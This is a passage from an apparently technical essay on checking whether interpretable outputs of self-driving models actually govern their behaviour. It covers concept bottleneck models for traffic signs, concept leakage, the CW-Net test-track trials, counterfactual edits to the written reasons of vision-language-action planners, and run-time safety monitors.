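An omission in the diagram can therefore carry over into the network. If a tracked object matches no detection, is not in a hidden area and is within range, the diagram classes it as a false positive, meaning it was never there. None of the seven decisions allows for a real pedestrian in plain view whom the detector has missed. The diagrams assume perfect helpers that correct the detector's errors. Human labels can do this in training, but they are not available on the road. Thérien and Czarnecki acknowledge that their diagrams may be incomplete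 and could cause the network to make errors, and that they have no firm guarantee that the network's reasoning will match the diagrams. They leave the question of how useful the design is to future work.

Causal diagrams can also help correct for misleading records. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 readings, 200 are from junctions. Drivers brake in 80% of the readings at junctions and 10% elsewhere, whether or not a billboard is in view. But billboards are more common at junctions, so braking is more common overall when a billboard is in view.

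| | Readings with a billboard | Of which braking | Readings without a billboard | Of which braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At junctions | 120 | 96 | 80 | 64 |
| Elsewhere | 80 | 8 | 720 | 72 |
| All | 200 | 104 (52%) | 800 | 136 (17%) |

A model that sees only the totals would learn that billboards make drivers brake. An engineer who knows about the junctions can use a formula called backdoor adjustment:

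P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, z) P(z)

Here Y is braking, S is whether a billboard is present, and z is the type of place. "do(S)" means setting S by intervention, and the sum runs over both types of place. The result is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 24% with or without a billboard, so the billboard no longer appears to cause braking. If nobody had recorded which readings came from junctions, the engineer could not make this correction.

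Tang and colleagues apply this idea to VAD, using a causal diagram they drew themselves. They have no direct record of the hidden factors, so they sort the internal values of a trained model into 19 clusters and use the clusters as substitutes. On the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, their model completed 19.4% of routes, compared with 14.2% for the small version of VAD. This improvement does not show that the diagram's arrows are correct or that any cluster represents something like a junction.

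### Testing a link after reading it

An engineer can read the lamp tree to learn how it will respond to the lamp, but she needs evidence from outside the tree to check whether that response is right. Physics is enough to check some rules, such as one that compares the gap with the car's stopping distance. For others, she needs situations in which the signal and the hazard occur separately. In a simulator, she could light the lamp on an empty road, then switch it off as the car approaches a stationary lorry. The car would brake unnecessarily in the first test and hit the lorry in the second.

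Readability helps her choose these tests. The tree uses one signal, so she knows immediately what to vary. With a network such as GTRS, researchers first had to search for a concept unit to vary. But both kinds of model have to be tested on the same scenes to show whether a cause in the model is also a cause on the road. Ordinary recordings may contain few of these scenes, so developers may have to stage them in simulation or on a test track.

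They may also have to repeat the tests after retraining. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change some of the other graphs in their model, because the features are correlated. A graph that experts had approved could then change, even though its name and the patients' records stayed the same.

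## Whether a readable concept layer connects sensor data to the decision

The proof about the repaired braking tree assumed a correct gap reading, but in a car that relies on cameras, a neural network estimates the gap from pixels. If the network overestimates a true gap of 40 m by 10%, the tree receives a reading of 44 m and does not brake, although a car closing at 20 m/s needs 43.3 m to stop.

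An engineer who knows how large such errors can get can allow for them. Suppose the reading r never exceeds the true gap by more than a fraction e. The true gap is then at least r/(1 + e), so the car has room to stop whenever

r ≥ (1 + e) × D(v)

where D(v) is the stopping distance from the earlier proof. With e = 0.1 and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the threshold rises from 44 m to 47.7 m. If the network can also report a closing speed 10% below the true one, a reading of 20 m/s may mean 22.2 m/s, and the threshold has to be 57.5 m.

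This repair works only if the error never exceeds a known limit, and tests on recorded scenes cannot establish one. A network whose distance estimates are usually accurate to within 2% might be off by 50% for a white lorry against a bright sky. It might also miss the lorry, in which case the tree would receive no gap value and no choice of threshold would help.

### Deciding from named concepts

Some researchers try to make the network itself partly readable. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts from an image, then decides from those concepts alone. It has two parts, g and f:

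image x → g → concepts c → f → label y

The whole model computes y = f(g(x)), so the image can affect the label only through the concepts. An engineer can overwrite one concept and see how the label changes. The developers choose the concepts in advance and label the training images with them, so the concepts have names from the start, unlike those that Motzkus and Bernhard found in GTRS.

Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, applied concept-based models to traffic signs. They considered a motorway assistant that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign, so the dangerous mistake is to miss one. Their images came from a public German dataset with 43 classes of sign, photographed in varied light and sometimes partly hidden. They described the signs with 43 concepts in five groups: main colour,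 border colour, shape, number and symbol. For example, a roadwork sign has a white main colour, a red border, a triangular shape and a construction-site symbol.

They trained g, a large image network, to predict the concepts, then turned each prediction into a yes or no and trained f to name the sign from these answers. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network of the same design as g to name the sign directly from the image. They repeated the experiment 50 times with different random starting values.

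| Measure | Concept bottleneck model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, mean of 50 runs | 97.34% | 99.06% |
| Recall, mean of 50 runs | 95.72% | 98.63% |
| Precision, mean of 50 runs | 96.70% | 98.66% |
| Accuracy, best run | 98.15% | 99.55% |

Recall is the share of each sign's images that the model recognises, and precision is the share of its answers for each sign that are correct. Both are averaged over the signs. On average, the concept model made almost three times as many errors as the ordinary network, and its recall for roadwork signs was about two percentage points lower.

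Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that this loss of accuracy conflicts with Rudin's view that interpretable models need not be less accurate. They attribute the loss partly to the yes-or-no concepts and partly to a design they could still refine. The gap between the best runs is slightly smaller than the average gap, which modestly supports the idea that better training would help.

### What the correct answers show

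The researchers also counted how often the concepts and the label were right together.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 images | 57 images |
| Label wrong | 0 images | 285 images |

The model never misclassified a sign when it had recognised all the sign's concepts, and they take this zero as evidence that the model is coherent. The evidence is weaker than the number of images suggests, because each class of sign has its own set of concepts and f receives only yes-or-no values. Every photograph of a stop sign with all its concepts right therefore gives f the same input. The 12,288 images tested f on at most 43 different inputs, which an engineer could have checked without any photographs.

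The check is still useful. If f is right whenever the concepts are right, the model cannot be wrong more often than g gets a concept wrong, which in this test was on 342 of 12,630 images, or 2.7%. The engineer can then concentrate on g, although she still has to find out how often it fails on real roads.

It is harder to know what f does when g makes a mistake. With 43 yes-or-no concepts, f has about 8.8 trillion possible inputs, and it is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, so nobody can read its answers off its parameters. The engineer could replace f with a table of 43 rows, one for each sign, that gives no answer when the concepts match no row. That would make the second half of the model readable, but g would still be an opaque image network. Naming the concepts does not make either half readable, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues accept that g "can still be considered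 black-box".

The 57 images with a right label and a wrong concept are a different problem, because an explanation that used the wrong concept would be false. In one, the model correctly named a sign that ends an 80 km/h speed limit but reported a red border that the sign does not have, possibly because of the dark background.

### The missed roadwork sign

The best concept model misclassified one roadwork sign in the test set. Its concept part, g, correctly detected a white main colour, a red border and a triangular shape, but missed the construction-site symbol. A white triangle with a red border and no symbol is a yield sign, so f classified it as "yield". In the imagined motorway assistant, the car would have kept control as it approached the construction zone.

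The function f gave the right answer for the concepts it received. If f were replaced by a readable table, a reviewer would have found no error in it, and a proof that f names every sign correctly from its concepts would still have held. The concept layer helps locate the fault by showing which concept was missing, but it does not show why g missed the symbol or which other photographs would cause the same mistake.

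Costa de Araujo and colleagues suggest rules that a car could apply to the concepts while driving. A sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, and at most three numbers and three symbols. They also measure how severe a failure is by counting the wrong concepts in each image.

| True sign | Number of wrong concepts | Model's answer | Do the rules flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
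| Roadwork | 1 | Yield | No |
| End of 80 km/h limit | 1 | Correct | No |
| Beware of ice or snow | 7 | Keep right | No |
| Priority road | 3 | No entry | Yes |

The rules flag the priority-road sign because g recognised neither its colour nor its shape. They pass the snow warning, even though g got all its concepts wrong, because a blue, round sign with an arrow is possible. Such rules can detect an impossible combination of concepts, but not a possible one that belongs to a different sign.

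The number of wrong concepts is also a poor guide to danger. The missed roadwork sign, the failure the assistant most needs to avoid, involved only one wrong concept. The snow warning involved seven, and the researchers attribute that failure to a poor photograph.

The concept "construction-site symbol" has a further weakness, because in the training data it is true exactly when the correct label is "roadwork". The researchers assigned concepts to each class of sign, not to each photograph, and only the roadwork sign has this symbol. g could therefore predict the concept from anything that distinguishes the roadwork photographs, such as a strip of orange barrier at the edge of the picture, and a test on similar photographs would still count the concept as right. The barrier would be a false cause like the brake lamp in the earlier tree, but hidden by a sensible concept name. Costa de Araujo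 and colleagues recognise that when concepts are highly correlated, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned each one.

Traffic signs also suit this method unusually well because they are designed with standard colours, shapes and symbols. The researchers point out that a pedestrian is much harder to break down into concepts.

### Concept leakage

A concept's value can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a braking model has the concept "pedestrian ahead", with a value between 0 and 1. One pedestrian is waiting at the kerb and another is stepping into the road. Both are ahead, so both values should be close to 1, but the car needs to brake only for the second.

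If developers train g and f together to brake at the right times, the model can improve by giving waiting pedestrians a value of 0.7 and pedestrians stepping out a value of 0.95. The second part, f, then brakes for values above 0.8. A reader who sees 0.7 will probably think the model is less certain about the pedestrian, when the value encodes what the pedestrian is doing. This is concept leakage, in which information other than the named concept passes through the concept's value and affects the decision.

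Leakage becomes visible when someone corrects a concept. An engineer who clearly sees the waiting pedestrian might change the concept's value from 0.7 to 1. The value is now correct, but the car brakes for someone who is standing still.

Information theory can measure this leakage in bits. Suppose half the pedestrians in the data are waiting and half are stepping out. The true answer to "is there a pedestrian ahead?" is yes for all of them, so it provides no information about whether to brake. The leaky value separates the two groups perfectly, so it provides one extra bit of information, which is the leakage.

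*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) develops two scores, based on information theory, for measuring leakage. One measures how much information about the final answer leaks into a concept, and the other measures how much information about the other concepts leaks into it. The scores predicted well how differently models would perform after someone corrected their concepts. The paper considers this response to correction the only robust sign of interpretability in a concept bottleneck model, and warns that a leaky model may be unsafe for critical decisions.

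Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that the natural remedies for leakage did not fully work. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) still lists leakage among the common weaknesses, along with concepts that depend on one another and vulnerability to adversarial attack. One remedy adds unnamed variables to carry whatever the named concepts leave out. The named concepts can then keep their meanings, but the decision depends partly on variables that nobody can interpret. Another remedy penalises the model during training for storing information in a concept's value beyond the concept itself.

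Costa de Araujo and colleagues chose yes-or-no concepts for this reason. With a cut-off of 0.5, the values 0.7 and 0.95 both become "yes", so f receives the same value for both pedestrians. This removes the leaked information and probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

A yes-or-no concept can still mean something other than its name. If g and f learn together, g might give waiting pedestrians a value below 0.5, so that "pedestrian ahead: no" means "no need to brake". The traffic-sign researchers avoided this by training g first, without f, but then trained f on the concepts that g predicted, including its mistakes. If g often adds a red border to dark photographs of one sign, f can learn that this wrong combination usually means that sign. This may explain some of the 57 right labels with wrong concepts. Training f on the true concepts would remove that possibility, but f might then be less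 accurate when g makes errors.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the evidence is often inconclusive on whether leakage makes models less interpretable, and that eliminating it would make models impractical under common real-world constraints. The second point is somewhat persuasive for driving, because no list of concepts is likely to include everything that matters. For example, a braking model whose only concept is whether a pedestrian is ahead should also use any other information available to it.

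For validation, though, an engineer who checks f has to assume that each value represents the concept it is named after, and leakage breaks that assumption even if the car drives better. In the pedestrian example, she could add "stepping into the road" as a separate concept. The model would then get the information it needs from a named concept that she can test.

### A concept layer in a real car

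Researchers have also used concept layers to make driving decisions. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, 2024) used one to predict control commands from driving scenes and reported performance competitive with that of unnamed features. The best-known test in a real car used CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), from MIT and the driverless-taxi company Motional. The figures below come from the preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024). *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

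CW-Net modifies an existing planner, which works as follows.

1. Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of objects, with no camera image.
2. A neural network proposes several candidate paths.
3. For each path, the network combines the path with the scene to produce a list of numbers, zᵢ.
4. A final layer, R, gives each path a score for how closely it resembles human driving, and the car takes the path with the highest score.

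Kenny and colleagues replaced only the final layer:

rᵢ = R(zᵢ) became rᵢ′ = R′(C(zᵢ))

C is a classifier that produces values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and R′ is a new layer that uses these values to score the path. The rest of the network is unchanged. C was trained on driving scenes labelled by type, and R′ was trained to choose the same paths as the original planner. As with the VIPER trees, the copy does the driving, so Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another does not apply directly.

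The original planner learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training set for CW-Net's concepts had 130 million examples.

In simulation on nuPlan, the new planner's results were within 1% of the original's on every measure of driving. Its concept predictions were often wrong, with a mean accuracy of 54%, precision of 23% and recall of 77%. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.31, and the score for "close to cyclist" was 0.00. MIT AeroAstro's account describes the concepts as accurate in a wide range of settings but gives no figures.

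R′ receives only concept values, yet it reproduces the original planner's driving almost perfectly even though the concepts are inaccurate. The candidate paths it ranks all belong to the same scene, so a label such as "close to cyclist" would often fit all of them or none, and would then not help rank them. Small differences between the concept values probably carry other information about each path, which would be leakage. The concepts may also be more accurate than they appear, since a scene can contain a stopped vehicle without having that label.

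### Three stops on a test track

Kenny and colleagues then put CW-Net in a real car on a closed course, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. A screen showed the concept values for the chosen path as percentages.

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The screen showed a peak in the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" just before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same concept values. This ruled out the cone as the cause but did not show what made the planner react as if there were a stopped vehicle. A more direct test of the explanation would hold that concept at zero and check whether the planner still stopped the car.

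In another test, the car stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone had caused the stop, but the screen showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the concept's value fell and the car set off again. This test used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts ran alongside the scoring layer and did not determine the choice of path. The result therefore supports the claim that the concept was a good predictor of what the car would do, but not that it caused the stop.

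The cyclist test matters most for validation. The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, so someone who judged it by its behaviour would have passed it. But the concept "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver noticed this and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds.

A later analysis showed that the driver was right to be cautious. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner did not account for the cyclist and chose paths that would have led to a collision. A separate set of rules overrode the planner and stopped the car. MIT AeroAstro describes this as emergency braking that began when the car got too close. Tomov (2026) explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the planner was an earlier, experimental version with notable gaps.

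This is good evidence that a concept layer can draw attention to a fault even when the planner behaves safely. But the low reading did not identify the fault. A concept classifier with an F1 score of 0.00 fails to recognise cyclists in general, so the reading could have been just as low if the planner had responded to the cyclist through another concept. The researchers needed the later analysis to establish what had happened.

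They also tested whether the explanations persuade other people. In an online study, 120 participants saw simulations of the main events of the three track tests, one group with CW-Net's explanations and the other with generic ones. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken idea of what the car was doing. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with generic ones (standard deviations 1.63 and 0.89), a very large effect (Cohen's d = 1.58).

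Since the driver's first idea was wrong in all three situations, trusting the screen always led participants in the right direction, so the study could not show whether they would also accept a misleading explanation. MIT AeroAstro reports that in larger online studies, which used situations recorded in Las Vegas, the explanations made people significantly better at predicting what a car would do. Better prediction helps a safety driver decide when to take over, but a driverless taxi has no safety driver.

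### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because R′ scores the paths from the concept values alone. If those values stay the same, nothing else in the scene can change the scores. This follows from the network's design and needs no experiment to confirm it. In the traffic-cone test, the explanation was faithful in this sense even though the stopped vehicle it cited did not exist.

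The property covers only the step from concept values to scores, and the screen does not show all of that step. Suppose R′ adds two concepts, and the planner must choose between stopping and driving on.

| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Drive on | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

The car stops, and the screen shows "approaching stopped vehicle: 90%". But that value is the same for both paths the planner compared, so setting it to zero for both would not change the decision. The car stopped because the paths differed in the other concept. To find this out, an engineer would need the values for the rejected path as well as the chosen one.

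The steps before the concepts remain opaque. Neural networks generate the paths and compute the numbers from which C derives its concepts, so R′ can choose only among those paths. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles those labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but not why it classified the scene that way. The perception software that lists the objects runs even earlier.

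Causal faithfulness also covers only the planner's decisions. In the cyclist test, the backup rules stopped the car while the planner was choosing to continue. This is a counterexample to Tomov's claim about CW-Net that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". Explaining why the car braked would have required a record of those rules.

The analysis traced the planner's failure to its inputs, which lacked suitable features for cyclists. The concept layer could not have made up for this, since it can work only with what the planner receives. Comparing the objects that perception reports with the features that the planner accepts might have revealed the gap before anyone drove the car towards a cyclist.

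## Whether readable outputs of end-to-end models govern the driving

CW-Net's planner received a list of objects from separate perception software. An end-to-end model doesn't separate perception from planning in this way, and Kuznietsov and colleagues found no end-to-end method that was interpretable by design. Instead, developers usually have these models output readable information alongside the planned path. A screen might show a box around a pedestrian and a plan to slow down before reaching her, but the model may have computed that plan without using the box.

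*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) sorts methods for making end-to-end models more interpretable into five groups. Some models highlight the parts of the image they weight most. Some take readable inputs, such as a labelled view of the road from above. Others learn extra tasks, such as detecting objects or forecasting their movement, whose results people can inspect. Others produce a cost map, which assigns a predicted cost to each place on the road and is used to rank candidate paths. The newest models write their reasons in words.

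Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's method trains a driving network so that its internal features respond to small, distinct regions of the camera image. They report fewer traffic violations in simulation and measure how closely the highlighted regions correlate with the control signals. To find out whether a highlighted region caused the car to brake, an engineer would have to cover that region and run the network again.

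### Two ways to connect a display to a plan

Let x be the sensor data, h the network's hidden values, d the displayed output (such as a list of objects) and p the planned path. The model always computes h from x and d from h. It can then compute the path in two ways:

- in series, from the display alone: p = P(d)
- in parallel, from the hidden values: p = P(h)

In a series model, the planner works from the readable output d, so deleting a pedestrian from d leaves the planner with no pedestrian to brake for. In a parallel model, the path stays the same even if an engineer deletes all of d, so d doesn't explain why the car brakes, though it may still describe the scene accurately.

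Many models that write reasons compute the path from both d and h, so that p = P(d, h). The words can then affect the path, but they may not. To find out whether they do, an engineer has to keep the sensor data fixed, remove or alter d, and compute the path again. This resembles activation patching, except that the engineer changes something the model shows to people.

### Planning without seeing

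The first evidence that readable outputs might not matter much came from a simpler experiment that removed the camera images. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied planners on nuScenes. Tests on nuScenes are open-loop, meaning the planner never drives. Researchers compare its path for the next three seconds with the one a human driver took.

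Li and colleagues built Ego-MLP, a small network that receives only the car's speed, acceleration and turning angle, plus a driving command, and no camera images.

| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Paths that hit an obstacle | Paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (own motion, no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
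| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

The blind network did about as well as UniAD and VAD on the two standard measures, distance from the recorded path and collisions with obstacles. When Li and colleagues fed blank images to a version of VAD that also received the car's own motion as input, its object detection and mapping failed completely, but its planning scores hardly changed. Setting the speed input to 100 m/s, by contrast, produced absurd paths. So the objects and maps that VAD displayed cannot have had much influence on its planning in these scenes.

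However, on the road-edge measure that Li and colleagues added (last column), UniAD's paths hit the edge about half as often as Ego-MLP's, so the cameras were contributing something that the standard measures missed. Most nuScenes scenes also show straight driving, where a car's recent motion predicts its next movement very well. The experiment shows that a planner can score well without using its display, but not whether the display would also go unused on a harder road.

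*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose perception, prediction and planning modules run in parallel. The modules train together and share a hidden view of the scene from above, but none depends on another's output. An operator can therefore switch off the perception and prediction modules while the car is driving, which makes the model nearly three times as fast. The model still produces a plan without them, so no experiment is needed to show that the plan does not depend on the displayed map.

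Training the modules together may still have helped the planner by pushing the shared layer to represent lanes and vehicles. If so, the display is decent evidence that the planner had access to this information, but it doesn't show whether the planner used it for a particular decision.

### Written reasons

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes text about the scene, such as "slow down for the pedestrian entering the crosswalk", and then outputs a path. The part of the model that produces the path can usually use this text, so these models are better candidates for a readable causal link than PARA-Drive.

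In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasons help. They collected about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan and had GPT-4.1 write a reason for what the human driver did in each. They then trained versions of the same vision-language model with different information. The scores below are out of 100 and are for three-second plans.

| Cameras | Written reasons | Own motion and route | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
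|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No | No | Yes | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Neither learning to write reasons nor having visual input affected the scores. Song and colleagues also took the trained model that wrote reasons, replaced the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene, and let it go on to generate the path. Its scores fell by only about 0.2 points.

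Another test mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, so a car that had drifted left appeared to have drifted right. The planned manoeuvre changed direction, but in every case inspected, the model still wrote correct reasons for the original manoeuvre.

The planner with no cameras limits what these results show about reasons. It scored as well as the others even though it cannot detect a red light, so the test can hardly have required any of them to respond to one. Replacing the camera images with a different scene also lowered the full model's score by less than 0.3 points. The full model did not use its written reasons because it used almost nothing except its own motion, and a model that does use the camera images might also use its reasons.

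### Editing the reasons of finished models

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment on four released models. Two of them, from NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, generate a single sentence giving the decision and its cause, and a second network then generates the path using the language model's internal values. Alpamayo-R1 was trained by imitation, and Alpamayo-1.5 by imitation and reinforcement learning. The other two models, AutoVLA and ORION, generate longer text.

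For each scene, Manalu and colleagues let the model write its reason and plan a path. They then edited the reason, kept the images the same and had the model plan again. The effect of an edit is the average distance between the points of the two paths. Since a network may react to any change of wording, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

Δ = distance moved after the edit − distance moved after the paraphrase

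They blanked the cameras too, to see how far each model's path moved when it lost sight of the road.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.11 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 3.28 m |

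The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes. All four models clearly use their cameras, which resolves the doubt about Song and colleagues' model.

Deleting the reason and changing it suggest opposite conclusions about how much AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 rely on it. Deleting the reason changes AutoVLA's path but barely affects Alpamayo-1.5's. However, AutoVLA's path also moved by 0.44 m when the researchers replaced its reason with a row of full stops, more than when they rewrote the decision. AutoVLA seems to depend on having some normal text in that position, and much less on what the text says. For Alpamayo-1.5, a false reason does change the path. The model probably gets enough information from the images that a true reason adds little, while a false one conflicts with them.

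Alpamayo-1.5's words have a weak causal link to its path. The strongest edit moved the path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. If a car travelling at 10 m/s braked to a halt at 5 m/s² instead of holding its speed, its path over the next four seconds would differ by nearly 12 m on average. Many of the edits were much milder than changing "go" to "stop", so a 12 m shift would not be expected, but 0.64 m suggests that the model usually kept most of its original plan.

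ORION's result is less surprising, because its planner receives a summary from inside the language model and not the text itself.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 reasons that called for contradictory behaviour, and its path did not change at all. They tested only one scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues found a small average effect across 349 recorded events, which is the better estimate. The two results are compatible if the stated reasons affect the path in some scenes but not in others.

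Chembu and colleagues' main experiment tests whether models that understand causes in a scene also plan better. They asked 13 models 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions correlated at only −0.1 with the error in the planned paths. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still quite possible. Even a strong correlation would not show that any single model bases its plan on what it writes.

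### When the words match the path

A model's stated reason can also describe a different manoeuvre from the one it plans. Manalu and colleagues took unedited outputs in which the reason mentioned going left or right, and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its stated reason in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both about the 50% expected by chance.

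The measure may be unfair to the Alpamayo models. Their sentences often describe small movements, such as nudging left around a stopped truck. If the road bends to the right, a car that nudges left still finishes to the right of where it started. Measuring the path against the centre of the lane would avoid this.

AutoVLA's path matches its explanation about nine times in ten, but rewriting the explanation hardly changes the path. The two probably agree because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which can shape both without either affecting the other. This agreement would probably lead a passenger to trust the explanations, but it does not show that the car acts on them.

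Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene instead of the words. They used an image editor to remove the object that a model had named, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasons never treated the missing object as still present, but the paths did not always change with the reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its decision from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed roughly where it had been. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

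### Training the words and the path to agree

If a model's stated reasons don't match its planned paths, developers can reward it for making them match. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, including one NVIDIA researcher, first tested whether ordinary training already does this (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, 2026). An annotator compared the reasons given by two versions of Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, in 200 scenes. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasons were no better or were worse.

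They then trained a separate network, Pinocchio, to judge whether each step of a model's output fits the others: the description with the image, the justification with the description, the manoeuvre with the justification, and the path with both the manoeuvre and the justification. According to an AI judge, a planner rewarded for passing these checks passed all of them in 61% of German test scenes, compared with 43% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths and 57% for one trained with an existing method for improving reasons. Its average path error was slightly higher than that of the accuracy-trained planner, at 4.32 m compared with 4.17 m.

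Foutter and colleagues also edited fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their planner recognised the hazard and responded because of it in 7.6% of the scenes (about five), against 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the low totals matter more than the difference. For every planner, a correct reason followed by a matching path was rare in these artificial emergencies, which none had been trained to expect.

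A model's plan will be consistent with its written reasons if it depends on them, but the two may also be consistent when the model computes the plan another way. In the earlier formula, p = P(d, h), the hidden values h can determine the path while the words d only match it. Rewarding agreement between words and path might even make this problem harder to notice, because it removes the contradictions that would have exposed it.

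Other developers are changing the form of the reasons. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes a move from free text to structures that organise driving-related information before the model decides. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) replaces sentences with two to six short codes for driving intentions, which help generate the path. An engineer can swap one code for another and see whether the path changes, and wording is less likely to confound the test. But six codes cannot fully specify the shape of a path, so the remaining detail has to come from elsewhere in the model. The engineer would still need to measure how much of the path the codes control.

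*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes a model that reasons without words. It proposes one second of movement, predicts in an internal code how the scene would develop, and repeats this along two branches before choosing a path. The proposed movements use the same vocabulary as the final path, so a person could plot them on a map, but the predicted scenes are not designed for people to read. This reasoning may be more closely tied to the driving because it does not have to be translated into English.

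### Using the display as a check

Developers can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that a displayed output can make a car safer without explaining its plan, because software can use the output to check the plan before the car acts. Kuznietsov and colleagues treat interpretable monitoring and interpretable design as separate roles for explainable AI.

Suppose an end-to-end model outputs a path along with a list of detected objects and forecasts of their movement. A short program can calculate how close the car would come to each object at each moment and reject any path that comes within a metre of one. Engineers can read that rule and prove properties of it, much as they could with the braking tree. The rule applies however the network arrived at the path. Something similar happened in the CW-Net cyclist test, where separate rules stopped the car for a cyclist that the planner had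 disregarded.

Computing the path from the displayed objects is best for explanation but bad for this kind of checking, because a pedestrian missing from the display is then missing from both the plan and the check. If the model instead computes the path and the display in parallel, the check has some chance of catching what the planner missed. The most independent check would use its own perception network and preferably its own sensors.

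How much a shared hidden layer costs depends on how often the same failure affects both parts. Say the planner overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000, and the display misses one in 100. If these failures are independent, both happen together once in 100,000 pedestrians. Now suppose that in half of the planner's failures, the shared layer has lost the pedestrian altogether, so the display misses her too. The rate at which both fail is then

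0.0005 + 0.0005 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. The check has halved the planner's failures instead of cutting them by a factor of 100. A developer who wants credit for the check in a safety case therefore needs to measure how often the two fail together, and the display's own accuracy will not reveal that.

Weng and colleagues say that PARA-Drive gains its speed without compromising interpretability or safety. This is true of the monitor's checks only while the modules are running. If an operator switches off object detection to get the full gain in speed, the monitor has no objects to compare with the planned path unless another system supplies them.

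Written reasons are harder to check automatically. A program that rejected every path ending on the opposite side from the stated direction would have rejected 84 of Alpamayo-1.5's 155 paths, many of which may have been safe. A learned judge could allow for bends in the road, but it would also make mistakes. Pinocchio has a balanced accuracy of 87%, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples. If a judge were right 87% of the time on both, and one path in 100 contradicted its reason, about 15 of every 16 alarms would be false. That many false alarms may be acceptable for choosing which recordings an engineer should review, but not for deciding when a car should brake.

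Object lists and maps suit run-time checks better, since a program can compare positions and distances directly. They still need a check on whether perception is working. When given blank images, VAD kept planning after its object detection and mapping had failed. A monitor that checked only for collisions could approve the path because no objects were detected. If it also checked for lane markings on a mapped road, it could stop the car when they were missing from the output.

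## Whether people and software can check a readable model at driving scale

A rule that stops the car when lane markings are missing fits on one line, and the earlier braking proof covered a single leaf. A planner for city traffic needs many more rules. An engineer can read them or check them with a program such as an SMT solver, and the program may be able to check models far too large for her to read.

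### Checking one tree leaf by leaf

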